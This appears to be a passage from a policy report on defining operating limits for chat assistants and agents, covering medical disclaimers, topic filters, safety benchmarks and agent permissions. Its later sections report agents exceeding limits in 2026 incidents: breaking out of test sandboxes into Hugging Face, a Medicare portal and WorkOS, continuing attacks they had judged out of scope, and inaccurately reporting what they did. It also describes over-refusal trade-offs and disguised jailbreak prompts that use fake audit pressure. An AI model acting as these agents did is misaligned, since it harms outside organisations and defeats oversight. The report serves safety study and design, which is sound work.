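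Anthropic's September 2025 policy required a qualified professional to review consumer-facing advice in high-risk areas, including health, law and finance. This requirement applied mainly to businesses that use Anthropic's assistant, Claude, to advise other people. In January 2026 the company advertised that Claude could summarise subscribers' medical histories and explain their test results in plain language. A subscriber who asks Claude directly gets an explanation that no professional has reviewed.

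Neither company clearly contradicted itself, since explaining a result isn't the same as recommending treatment. But the distinction is hard to maintain in conversation. An assistant can explain that a potassium result is above the normal range, but the user will often then ask whether to stop taking a medicine that raises potassium.

### Disclaimers

Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, measured how often models released between 2022 and 2025 added a disclaimer to their medical answers. They collected 500 medical questions based on common internet searches, with 100 on each of five topics: symptoms and treatment, emergencies, medicines, mental health, and test results. They also used 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 photographs of skin conditions, with prompts such as "What does my chest X-ray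 mean?"

The researchers submitted each question and image to every model three times between February and April 2025. They counted an answer as having a disclaimer only if it stated that the model wasn't a medical professional or wasn't qualified to give medical advice, so advice to see a doctor didn't count.

For the written questions, 26.3% of answers from the 2022 model had a disclaimer. The average fell to 12.4% for models from 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. The fall is clear, but the 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Developers also differed widely within the same year. In 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash included a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers, compared with 2.5% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

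The figures for images are less reliable. Sharma and colleagues reported that the disclaimer rate fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but their results for individual models don't match the 2025 average. Gemini 2.0 Flash included a disclaimer for 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin photographs. The other three models from 2025 included almost none. Averaging all four gives about 10%, a much smaller fall than the one reported.

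How often the models gave disclaimers also didn't closely match the risk. GPT-3.5 Turbo included one in 80.7% of its answers on mental health but only 0.3% of those on medicines, where a wrong answer can lead directly to a wrong dose. When interpreting images, though, the models included more disclaimers if there were signs of serious disease.

Models that interpreted the images more accurately tended to include fewer disclaimers (*r* = −0.64), so the decline in disclaimers doesn't show that the answers became more dangerous. Sharma and colleagues also tested the models through the developers' APIs, so they would have missed any warning that a consumer app displays around the answer. The newest models they tested date from early 2025.

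The study recommends a disclaimer in every medical answer, adapted to the seriousness of the case. If the wording barely changed between answers, it wouldn't help a user tell a well-tested answer about hay fever from an untested one about a rare drug interaction. It might still make some users more careful, but the study didn't measure how people respond. In its discussion paper, FDA asks whether "talk to your doctor" makes an answer any less directive.

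### Who should have to show that a use is safe

One option is to hold makers to the uses they declare. This is fairly easy to enforce, because a regulator can compare a maker's claims with its evidence, and the approach has produced good evidence for products such as IDx-DR. The best objection is that it rewards makers for declaring less. The Commission's draft tries to correct this by counting broad claims as claims to high-risk uses, but a maker can avoid this by excluding those uses everywhere in its materials, even if it expects customers to continue them.

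Regulators could instead hold makers responsible for the uses they know about. A developer with millions of conversations about medicines on its servers couldn't avoid this by describing the assistant as a writing aid. But this approach would discourage developers from studying how people use their products. FDA removed a similar disincentive for device makers in 2021, when it changed its rule on knowledge of off-label use.

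A regulator could reduce developers' incentive to ignore how people use their products by requiring them to sample conversations and report the common uses. That would raise privacy concerns, and testing each common use could be very expensive. Suppose an assistant has 500 million conversations a week, and the regulator requires evidence for any use that accounts for at least 50,000 of them, or one in 10,000. If 2,000 uses qualify, and each needs 3,000 test cases without a serious error to show that the error rate is below one in 1,000, every new version needs 6 million graded answers. A regulator would have to limit the testing requirement to the uses that could do the most harm.

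Shifting the duties to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, makes most sense when the deployer knows the setting better than the developer does. A hospital that uses an assistant to draft discharge letters knows its patients and can check the drafts against their records. But deployers may not realise that they have taken on the duties. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* quotes a lawyer who calls the rule a potential "massive time bomb". The article gives the example of a company whose staff start screening CVs with Copilot after Microsoft has forbidden that use.

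For chat assistants used at home, the more basic objection is that there is no deployer. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes, and a parent asking about a child's medicine couldn't test the assistant anyway. Nobody has to show that the assistant's answers about children's doses are safe unless the developer does.

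## Specifying an envelope for a chat assistant

To show that its assistant gives safe answers about children's doses, a developer would first have to state what the claim covers, including which medicines, which ages and who is asking. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argued that general models need limits of this kind. Most assessments of AI systems cover general properties but not where people will use the system. She wrote that this makes the risk of general models "intractable" to evaluate, because they have too many applications, each with its own risks.

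She compared the problem with aircraft certification, where nobody certifies a generic vehicle for every purpose. Her rule is one risk assessment per intended use. A company that puts the same model in a bank and a clinic would do two assessments, even if the two settings share some hazards, because the causes and consequences of those hazards may differ.

To guide the assessor, Khlaaf extended the ODD to AI systems in general, with five categories:

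| Category | Main entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Application or domain | 17 | Human health, law, finance and economics |
| Users and agents | 8 | End users, data labellers, human overseers |
| Vector (where in the system a hazard arises) | 6 | Training data, the model, the interface |
| Protected characteristics | 19 | Age, disability, language |
| Assets | 7 | Computing power, data, money |

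The assessor goes through the categories and looks for hazards that arise from their interaction. Taking one main entry from each category gives 108,528 combinations (17 × 8 × 6 × 19 × 7), or 6,384 for a single application. An assessor could dismiss most of these quickly, but assessing one application is still a lot of work.

Khlaaf's categories are closer to a checklist for finding hazards than to the city taxi's ODD. Under the taxi's limit of "rain under 2.5 mm/h", two people with a rain gauge can agree on whether it may drive. A developer who starts from the category "human health" still has to write the limits that determine whether an assistant may answer a question about sleep.

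The proposal also leaves open how to determine each hazard's likelihood, which Khlaaf puts outside the paper's scope. Assessors need a method because they are supposed to rank hazards by severity and likelihood together. In one example, she rates the hazard of using a skin cancer classifier on darker skin, which its training data didn't represent properly, as "critical" and "probable".

For a chat assistant, the likelihood of harm depends on at least three rates: how often people ask a certain kind of question, how often the answer is wrong, and how often a wrong answer hurts somebody. Developers' records can help estimate the first rate.

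### A bank's assistant and a general one

*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) includes instructions for an imaginary banking assistant, BankHelper, that come close to a written envelope. BankHelper may explain how to activate a card, where to check a balance and how common account features work. It must not see account details, move money, give financial advice or collect PINs. If a customer asks for anything else, it has to reply with a fixed sentence saying what it can help with.

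The table sets out an envelope for an invented bank's assistant based on BankHelper, next to one for a general assistant. The last row isn't in Khlaaf's list.

| Field | Bank's assistant | Can the bank check or enforce it? | General assistant | Can the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Card activation, balance checks, common account questions | Partly, with instructions and a topic filter | Anything the usage policy allows | Partly, for the forbidden uses |
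| Users | Adult customers who have logged in | Yes, from its records | Almost anyone | Partly, since users state their own age |
| Vector | Typed messages in the bank's app | Yes, in software | Text, images, files, web pages | File types yes, contents no |
| Protected characteristics | Equally accurate answers for older customers and those with limited English | Yes, by testing matched questions | The same aim across every topic | Only for the topics it samples |
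| Assets | No access to accounts | Yes, by withholding access | Whatever users paste in or connect | Connections yes, pasted text no |
| Standard for a correct answer | The bank's published terms and procedures | Yes, staff can compare | Depends on the question | Only topic by topic |

The bank can fill in every row, and ordinary software enforces several of them. The application limit is the hardest to enforce because it depends on what a message means. "What interest do I pay on my card?" is a common account question, while "Should I use my savings to pay off my card?" asks for financial advice. But a customer could ask whether the card charges more interest than the savings account earns. The assistant could answer using only the bank's published rates, and the customer would learn much the same thing as from the advice.

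The developer of the general assistant can fill in each row, but most entries exclude very little. A tester also can't use them to decide which questions to try or what a good answer would be.

### What people ask a general assistant

Records of real conversations could also fill in the application row, by showing what people already use chat assistants for. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), researchers from OpenAI and two universities took one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations between May 2024 and June 2025. An AI model sorted the messages into 24 categories, so no researcher had to read them.

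Practical guidance, seeking information and writing together made up about 77% of messages. Tutoring and teaching alone accounted for 10.2%, and computer programming for 4.2%. This concentration weakens Khlaaf's claim a little, since a developer could cover a large share of messages by assessing a few broad uses.

But even a small share of ChatGPT's use is a large number of messages. Users sent about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025. Games and role play made up 0.4% of the sample, which is about 10 million messages a day at that volume.

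The categories are also much too broad to serve as tested uses. One combines health, fitness, beauty and self-care, so a question about a baby's fever is in the same category as one about face cream. Two others are called "Other" and "Unclear". Tests with one message from each of the 24 categories would have 100% coverage by this measure but would show almost nothing.

The mix of uses also changes quickly. Between July 2024 and July 2025, writing fell from 36% of use to 24%, while seeking information rose from 14% to 24%. Requests involving images and other media rose sharply in April 2025, after OpenAI released a new image generator. An average error rate measured on one year's messages may not hold for the next year's, as with the taxi that moved to a rainier city. Developers also can't safely rely on each other's figures. Chatterji and colleagues contrast their figure of 4.2% for programming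 with the 33% of work-related Claude conversations reported in an Anthropic study, though the two studies selected conversations differently.

The sample leaves out some people an envelope would most need to consider. It excludes users who said they were under 18, people who weren't logged in, and anyone who had opted out of sharing messages for training. It also excludes deleted conversations and business accounts.

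Suppose, generously, that a developer had tested kinds of request covering 99.9% of 2.5 billion daily messages. The other 0.1% would be 2.5 million messages a day. If one in 10,000 of those led to serious harm, that would be 250 cases a day. Reading all 2.5 million messages, at a minute each, would take about 5,200 people working eight-hour days.

If the bank's assistant gets 100,000 messages a day and its tests have the same 99.9% coverage, 100 messages a day fall outside them. One employee could read those in a morning and add the new kinds to the tests. The general assistant has too many uncovered messages for its developer to rely on people to read them. That number isn't by itself a reason to hold the assistant to a stricter standard per message, because having millions of other users doesn't make any one user worse off.

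### Instructions, filters and refusals

The simplest way to keep an assistant within its topic is to tell it to stay there. The bank puts its instructions in a system prompt, which the model receives before the customer's messages. More detailed instructions usually help, but they also lead the model to refuse more legitimate questions. When Lei and colleagues gave one model, Qwen-3 30B, only the first of eight paragraphs of instructions, it refused 30% of plainly off-topic questions. With all eight it refused 82%, but the share of legitimate questions it accepted fell from 77% to 71%.

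The bank can also add a topic classifier, a separate program that decides whether a message is on the permitted subject. *Fence* (2026) describes a version that checks the customer's question and the assistant's reply against a definition written for that product. Checking the reply helps when an innocent-looking question produces an off-topic answer. A classifier may also need earlier messages. Chatterji and colleagues gave theirs the previous ten, because a message such as "10 more" means nothing on its own.

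Developers can update a filter without retraining the main model. But *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (2024) points out that nobody can list every off-topic message, and that before launch there are often no real messages to learn from. The paper proposes having a language model invent examples. *Fence* reports that small models trained on invented examples did better than a large model given simple instructions. The filter is still a learned model, and it may do worse on real customer messages that differ from the invented ones.

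General assistants rely more on refusals that developers train into the model, mostly for harmful requests. This training does not teach the model to refuse a harmless chemistry question, so the bank has to set that limit through its own instructions or filter.

As with the taxi's flood detector, most of a filter's alarms can be false if real cases are rare. Suppose the bank's filter catches 95% of them and wrongly blocks 2% of legitimate ones:

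| Off-topic share of 100,000 daily messages | Correctly blocked | Missed | Wrongly blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,900 | 100 | 1,960 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 5 | 1,998 | 5% |

In the second case the filter turns away about 21 customers with proper questions for each off-topic message it stops. This may be a bad trade if the off-topic messages are mostly requests for jokes. It could be worthwhile if they are attempts to extract another customer's details, especially if a blocked customer can phone the bank.

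A general assistant's developer couldn't use such a filter for a rare forbidden subject. If one message in 100,000 concerned that subject, the filter would correctly block 23,750 of 2.5 billion daily messages and wrongly block about 50 million. The developer would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 to make wrong blocks as few as correct ones.

The model's instructions can catch some of the requests the filter misses, but both layers may fail on the same request. For example, a chemistry question worded as a banking task could get past both.

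### Testing whether models keep to a purpose

OffTopicEval measures how well models keep to a set topic. Lei and colleagues wrote instructions for 21 assistants, including a travel booking assistant, one that helps patients prepare for medical visits, and BankHelper. Each assistant got 50 questions on its own topic and 3,351 off-topic ones, taken from a collection of exam questions in subjects such as algebra and virology. The researchers also tested translations into Chinese and Hindi.

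They then had another model disguise the off-topic questions. For BankHelper, an algebra problem could become a request to choose the right transaction code from a menu, where the codes were the possible answers. The disguised message might add that a refusal would break a compliance audit.

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the share of on-topic questions accepted and the average of the two refusal rates. For Qwen-3 235B, the refusal rates of 99.32% and 28.70% average 64.01%, and the score is 2 × 99.05 × 64.01 ÷ (99.05 + 64.01), or about 78. These are some of the results in English:

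| Model | On-topic accepted | Plain off-topic refused | Disguised off-topic refused | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 100% | 95% | 95% | 97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 100% | 99% | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 99% | 98% | 63% | 89 |
| Mistral 24B | 73% | 100% | 76% | 80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 97% | 99% | 37% | 80 |
| Qwen-3 235B | 99% | 99% | 29% | 78 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 8% | 78% | 60 |
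| Llama-3.3 70B | 100% | 70% | 4% | 54 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 100% | 25% | 2% | 24 |

The best models did well, and newer ones may do better, since all of these models date from 2025 or earlier. But the results varied widely, so a bank that picks a cheaper model may get one that does much worse. Even closely related models can differ. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, Qwen-3 30B refused 93% of disguised questions, while Qwen-3 32B refused 4%. A bank that changes models therefore has to test its limits again.

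Once an assistant had answered one question that got past its limit, it was more likely to answer the next. Lei and colleagues gave an HR assistant a disguised question that its model was likely to answer, then asked it more disguised questions. The refusal rate for disguised questions fell from 69% to 3% for Llama-3.3 70B and from 93% to 29% for Mistral 24B. A failure rate measured on separate messages can therefore greatly underestimate the failure rate in a long conversation.

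Llama-3.3 70B refused 4% of disguised questions, but 85% when a reminder to go back to its instructions followed the customer's message. Its refusals of legitimate questions barely changed. The same reminder raised Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's refusals of legitimate questions from 3% to 43%.

The overall score can hide this kind of trade-off. Mistral 24B and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both scored 80, but Mistral refused more than a quarter of proper questions, while Flash-Lite answered most of the disguised questions. *BMMS* (Rhodes and Singer, 2026) proposes reporting a profile instead of a single score. Its suite takes an organisation's own rulebook and separately measures how far a system complies, how much of that compliance survives deliberate pressure, whether rewording a question changes the result, and whether the system has habits such as refusing too much. A bank could then decide which weakness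 matters more.

OffTopicEval's main limitation is that its off-topic questions are far from the assistant's topic. Many bank customers ask for something close to financial advice, but few ask about virology. Lei and colleagues reply that a model which can't recognise an obvious off-topic question can't be trusted with subtler rules. That is a reasonable case for using the benchmark as a minimum test, and they don't claim a high score is sufficient. When they disguised a coding question further, even ChatGPT-5 and Claude Opus answered it, although the instructions ruled it out.

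### Several rules at once

A more recent test, *Beyond Single-Policy* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), uses cases closer to the boundary. It contains rules for 30 imaginary companies and 900 customer questions that each involve at least two of the rules. For example, a company's chatbot may describe its food products but may not give personal medical advice, and a customer with diabetes asks which lunch to choose. The chatbot should describe the products without giving medical advice. It would be wrong to refuse outright or to recommend a meal for the customer's condition.

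Across nine models, 33.1% of the answers broke at least one requirement. GPT-5.5 did best, with errors in 15.9% of its answers, but it had also written the candidate questions, which may have helped it. When five of the models were given the same rules one at a time, their error rates were only 2.4% to 4.2%.

The difference is larger than we would expect from having more rules to break. If a model fails each rule 4.2% of the time, independently, it should fail about 12% of questions that involve three rules (1 − 0.958³). Nearly all of the questions involved two or three rules, yet even the best model failed almost 16% of them. A bank that tested each line of its instructions separately would overestimate how well its assistant handles them together.

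Liu and colleagues chose combinations likely to cause trouble, and an AI model graded the answers, so the 33.1% isn't an error rate for ordinary customers. The same goes for their small test of three real city government chatbots, which got 44 of 90 such questions wrong. But in 1,000 hand-labelled cases from deployed chatbots, 47.6% involved a combination of rules, and those cases were about three times as likely to go wrong.

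### How far narrowing the topic helps

A narrow purpose makes the bank's problem much easier. The bank can write tests from its own procedures, check the answers against its terms, and have staff read the messages that fall outside that purpose. It can also follow Khlaaf's rule of one assessment per use, since it has only one use to assess.

A topic limit doesn't make the conversations predictable, for the reasons given earlier about learned models and open language. Suppose a customer writes that a man from the bank's fraud team is on the phone and needs her new card activated immediately. The question is about card activation, so every topic filter should let it through. The usual instructions would be accurate but could help a thief. A good answer would tell her to hang up and call the number on the card. The bank can test for this case once somebody has thought of it, but a topic limit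 won't help anyone identify it.

Lei and colleagues mention a real failure that shows the same weakness. Air Canada had to honour an offer its chatbot made to a customer. The customer had asked about the airline's own fares, so even a perfect topic filter would have allowed the question.

The developer of a general assistant could write narrow envelopes for a few uses where mistakes do the most harm. For children's medicines, it could list the medicines on which it has tested the assistant, require the child's age and weight before the assistant gives a dose, and refer all other cases to a pharmacist. The assistant would still have to recognise which messages belong to that use. A parent asking about cough syrup after discussing soup recipes might write only "Are two spoonfuls all right for a toddler?"

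## Specifying an envelope for an agent that acts

The bank's assistant could do little damage, partly because the bank gave it no access to accounts. An agent that pays invoices or edits files needs that kind of access, and a topic limit does little to constrain how the agent uses it. But an agent affects the world mainly through its tools, which its developer chooses. The developer can therefore limit what the agent does without first listing every situation it might encounter.

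A developer can define an agent's permission boundary by what the agent is able to do or by what it is authorised to do. An agent may be able to delete a folder without being authorised to, and only a limit on what it is able to do will reliably stop it.

### Capping harm without capping novelty

Suppose an agent can choose among 20 actions at each of 50 steps. It has 20⁵⁰, or about 10⁶⁵, possible sequences. A developer who tested a million of them would have tried about one in 10⁵⁹. Most sequences are pointless, but there are still far too many sensible ones to test. The files and web pages the agent reads along the way add more variety.

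The developer can still cap the harm. If the agent can pay at most $200 per invoice and $1,000 a day, its payments can't cost the company more than $1,000 a day, whatever the invoices contain and whatever order it processes them in. Even if every day's work were untested (*u* = 1), the bound from the first section, *u* × *H*, would limit the average loss to $1,000 a day.

The daily limit matters most here because it caps the agent's total spending. Without it, the agent could make 50 payments of $200 and spend $10,000. If the company runs 100 copies of the agent, it has to apply the limit to their combined spending, or together they could spend up to $100,000 a day.

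Harm from leaked information is harder to cap because it depends on how actions combine. Reading a customer's file is harmless, and so is emailing a supplier, but an agent that can do both can email the file to the supplier.

*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) proposes limiting how many steps an agent may take on its own. Osogami is mainly concerned with catastrophes as severe as human extinction, but the reasoning also applies to smaller harms. In its simplest form, the rule allows sequences of *T* steps once we know that sequences of up to *T* − 1 steps carry very low risk. This resembles the way test pilots widen a flight envelope, except that no theory predicts what the extra step will do. If the agent can choose among 20 actions at each step, each extra step multiplies the number of possible sequences by 20. The rule also assumes that developers have already removed any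 action that is harmful by itself, such as deleting the only backup.

### An envelope in five parts

*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) proposes a written envelope for agents that work in regulated businesses. Its example is an agent that looks for money laundering at an American financial company.

| Part | What it sets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Actions the agent may take | Flag a transaction, file two kinds of official report, escalate to a person |
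| Domain scope | Subjects it may reason about | Money-laundering rules, customer identity checks, sanctions |
| Safety properties | Conditions that must always hold | Never tell a customer about a suspicious activity report on them |
| Governance constraints | Laws and regulators' guidance | US rules on reporting and record-keeping |
| Autonomy level | How much it may do without approval | Level 2: act within the limits and escalate when unsure |

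The autonomy levels run from 0, where a person approves every action, to 3, where the agent reports its actions only after taking them. The agent in the example is not allowed to approve loans or make trades. Unlike the city taxi's ODD, this envelope does not list the conditions the agent may work in, such as which customers or documents it can handle.

An agent complies if, at every step, its action is on the permitted list, its subject is in scope, and it breaks no safety or governance rules. The autonomy level isn't part of this test, so an agent that never escalated a doubtful case could still comply. Checking one step at a time can also miss patterns, such as a customer splitting a large deposit into several small ones to avoid a report. The researchers also propose separate rules for whole sequences of actions.

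An agent can also do harm while taking only permitted actions. Tuan and Sanyal ran a screening agent at a Vietnamese bank alongside the bank's normal process. The agent missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a faulty setting dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. No limit on the agent's permissions would have prevented this, since checking names was its job.

### What the pilot measured

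Tuan and Sanyal also tested a way of generating test scenarios from an ontology, a structured description of an industry's roles, rules and measures. An AI model wrote 1,800 scenarios for five combinations of industry and country. The researchers then used a model to judge how many of 125 regulatory requirements the scenarios covered. They compared four methods, which differed in what the model received before it wrote the tests:

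| Information for the test-writing model | Requirements covered | Full ontology better, after correction? |
|---|---|---|
| Role and industry only | 41% | No |
| Invented users and types of situation | 33.1% | Yes |
| Passages of text from the ontology | 45% | No |
| Full ontology | 48.3% | – |

Only the advantage over invented users remained statistically significant after the correction, which accounts for the higher chance of a false positive when making three comparisons. That advantage also appeared with two other test-writing models, but the evidence doesn't show that the full ontology covers more rules than a plain request does.

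The pilot measured how well tests cover rules, not how safely agents behave, so an agent could fail every test in a suite with 100% coverage. The better coverage also didn't help find faults. When the researchers planted 25 errors in agents' instructions, such as a wrong reporting threshold, the tests from the full ontology caught 40% of them with the main model, the lowest share of the four methods.

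There are also reasons to discount the coverage figures. The same AI model wrote and judged the main set of scenarios, and one researcher designed both the ontology and the list of requirements. The paper also discloses that Tuan founded the company whose platform the study evaluates.

The proposed certificate would approve an agent that passed at least 95% of its tests, a threshold that the researchers call illustrative and that no agent in the pilot reached. In a suite of 30 tests, an agent could fail one and still be approved, even if it failed by telling a suspect about a report. Passing all 30 would only show that its failure rate was below about 10% for that mix of tests, by the 3/*p* calculation.

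### Rules that ordinary code can enforce

Some rules don't need a pass rate, because a program outside the model can block every action that breaks them. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She et al., 2026) calls these programs symbolic guardrails. In one widely used test, an airline agent could cancel a flight the customer had already taken, because the rule against it appeared only in the agent's instructions. A program could check the flight's status and refuse the request.

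Hong and colleagues looked at the rules for three agents with narrow jobs, and found that fixed checks could enforce 93 of 126, or 74%. They then ran the agents with and without the checks. These are the results with GPT-5, on ordinary tasks:

| Agent | Rules a fixed check can enforce | Runs that broke such a rule without checks | Tasks completed, without and with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline bookings | 42 of 51 | 20% | 68%, 70% |
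| In-car voice assistant | 17 of 18 | 21% | 59%, 72% |
| Medical records | 34 of 57 | 23% | 59%, 67% |

Simple checks were enough for 95% of the enforceable rules. Most of these checks compare a request with a database before a tool runs. Others reject output in the wrong format, show the user a fixed confirmation question, or replace the model's wording with a template. Only five rules needed more complex code to control the order of actions or trace where information goes.

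With the checks on, violations of those rules fell to zero by construction, so that result provides no evidence about the other rules. The effect on task completion is more informative. Completion rose significantly for the car and medical agents and stayed about the same for the airline agent, although we might expect restrictions to reduce it. Hong and colleagues suggest that a blocked agent learns from the error message and tries a permitted route.

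Fixed checks couldn't enforce rules about tone, rules against making things up, rules that prescribe a procedure, or rules that rely on common sense. The airline agent, for instance, is not allowed to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and someone has to decide what counts as asking.

The medical results are also weaker than they look in the table. An AI model wrote the rules, and the researchers built checks for only 23 of the 34 enforceable ones. Ten of the other 11 required medical knowledge the researchers didn't have, such as the right dosage units for each medicine.

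A check can also rely on information from the agent it is checking. In the airline example, the agent supplies a customer's ID and the program compares it with the ticket owner's. An agent that supplied the owner's ID while acting for somebody else would pass the check. Taking the ID from the customer's login would be safer.

General-purpose agents are harder to check in this way. Of the 80 agent safety benchmarks Hong and colleagues reviewed, 55 tested general-purpose agents, and none of them included checkable rules that applied across tasks. An airline's cancellation tool does one thing, and a database field records whether the flight has left. A command line can run almost any program. The same delete command may remove temporary files or the only copy of somebody's work, and no database field records which files a person still needs.

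Replacing broad tools with specific ones helps even before anyone adds a check. When the medical agent had two generic tools for sending requests, it broke an enforceable rule in 39% of ordinary runs. With eight specific tools, it did so in 23%.

### An envelope for a coding agent

A coding agent needs broad tools, but its developer can limit where those tools work. Suppose a company wants an agent to fix a bug in its invoicing program. The limits below are invented.

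| Part | Limit | Enforced by |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Read and change its own copy of the code | A separate machine that holds only the copy |
| Commands | Anything on that machine | The same separation |
| Network | One internal server with approved software packages | Network rules outside the machine |
| Secrets | No passwords or keys for live systems | Not placing them on the machine |
| Irreversible acts | No releasing code, changing customer data, sending messages or deleting backups | Withholding access, so that a person must do these |
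| Length | 200 steps or two hours | A counter outside the agent |

The agent may delete any file on its machine, because it works on a copy and the company still has the original. Confining the agent to its machine is much easier than enforcing a rule about which files it may delete. But the package server is also part of the boundary, because a flaw in it could let the agent escape the machine.

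The company also has to decide which events count as an envelope exit, or as a warning that one is near:

- The network rules block a connection, and the agent looks for another way to make it.
- The agent finds a password that nobody gave it for the task.
- The fix requires changes outside the invoicing code.
- The same test fails after ten different attempts, so the task may be impossible.
- The agent reaches step 180.

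Software can detect the blocked connection and count the steps. Recognising an impossible task takes judgement, so the company can't rely on the agent to do it and also needs the step limit. The agent begins stopping at step 180 so that it has 20 steps left to save its work.

The stopping state is the agent's counterpart to a car's minimal risk condition, and it should leave the work recoverable. The agent finishes or reverses the operation in progress, saves its changes separately from the main code, and notes what remains to be done. An outside program, which must work even if the agent doesn't cooperate, then cuts the network connection and preserves the machine's disk. If the agent also saves every ten steps, a sudden stop loses at most ten steps of work.

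Some tasks have no safe stopping point without preparation. Suppose the agent has to convert 10,000 customer records to a new format and stops after 6,000. If it was changing the live records, the invoicing program now has to process records in two formats. Working on a copy avoids this problem, since customers notice nothing and a person can switch to the new records once all 10,000 have passed a check.

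The envelope limits what the agent does directly, but not what its code does later. The agent can't charge a customer, but if a reviewer misses a mistake and releases the code, the invoicing program could overcharge thousands of people. The safety argument therefore depends partly on reviewers, and the company needs evidence that they catch such mistakes.

### Agents that reached real organisations in 2026

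In July 2026, during cybersecurity tests at OpenAI, agents got past controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes this partly to tasks that offered no safe way to give up. The main test had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on an unauthorised message board.

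Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably outside the task's scope, but continued. Others declined to take part. OpenAI hadn't applied its product safeguards to these tests. It later found that running a model with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could cut the model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company had failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

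Other cases followed or came to light later. An OpenAI agent got past controls on Australia's Medicare statistics portal and opened non-public files, though investigators found no patient records among them, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026). Muncaster's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic disclosed a fourth case of its models entering other organisations' systems without authorisation. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

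The problem extends beyond the large developers. In October an AI security tool left a researcher's test environment and took customer data from WorkOS, an American software company. Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026) reports that WorkOS noticed five days after the first confirmed access, by which time the bulk download had finished. The researcher said it was an accident and reported deleting the data.

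### A bad boundary or a crossed one

Some of these cases may reflect a badly set boundary, which lets an agent do more than its developer intended. The agent can then cause harm without disobeying anyone, for example if a developer tells it to attack a system and gives it the address of a live one by mistake. Correcting the address solves that problem. It is more worrying if an agent ignores or works around a clear boundary. Correcting one setting won't remove that tendency, so the developer needs stronger barriers, different training or both.

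| Case | Fault in the boundary | Evidence that an agent crossed a clear limit |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | Unknown software flaws and missing safeguards | Strong: some agents' reasoning recognised the limit |
| OpenAI research model, 20 September | Configuration error | Some: the model was supposed to work offline |
| WorkOS, October | Not made public | Not made public |

The July case involved both faults. The barriers were weaker than OpenAI believed, but its agents also found and exploited the weaknesses, and some continued after identifying the problem while reasoning.

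In the September case, a research model in training used the configuration error to reach a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run didn't stop until about two and a half hours later. An agent that takes a step every ten seconds would take about 900 more steps in that time. Quickly detecting that an agent has left its envelope is of limited use if nothing stops it automatically.

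Outsiders often can't tell which kind of fault caused an incident. Manifold Security, an AI security company, collected 59 public reports of agents doing harm their operators hadn't intended. Only 24% fully disclosed the root cause, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

The clearest evidence of agents crossing a stated limit comes from simulations. In pre-release tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised attack on simulated software suppliers in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in some tests the model continued even after being told explicitly that anything not listed was out of scope. Sometimes it noted in its reasoning that an action was out of scope,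 then justified the action as harmless or not expressly forbidden. OpenAI's usual safeguards were off, and the model may have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation, so the figures don't predict how often this would happen in ordinary use.

OpenAI planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026, but shelved it after its own tests. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). The model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope. According to a Reuters report, CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, it pushed ahead without asking users for permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe. Astra was not the model in the July or September incidents.

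Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within scope and avoiding "laziness", or giving up when a task gets difficult (Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*). OpenAI says it now rewards models in training for recognising a broken task and asking for help or stopping safely. External limits also ease the trade-off. The company with the invoicing program can let its agent keep working on a failing test, because doing so on an isolated machine carries little risk as long as the isolation holds.

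GPT-6.1 Astra's reports to users on what it had and hadn't done were also sometimes inaccurate. The coding agent's stopping state includes a note, written by the agent, on what remains to be done, so the company should check that note against a record of the agent's actions that the agent can't edit.

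## Professional scope of practice as an envelope for general workers

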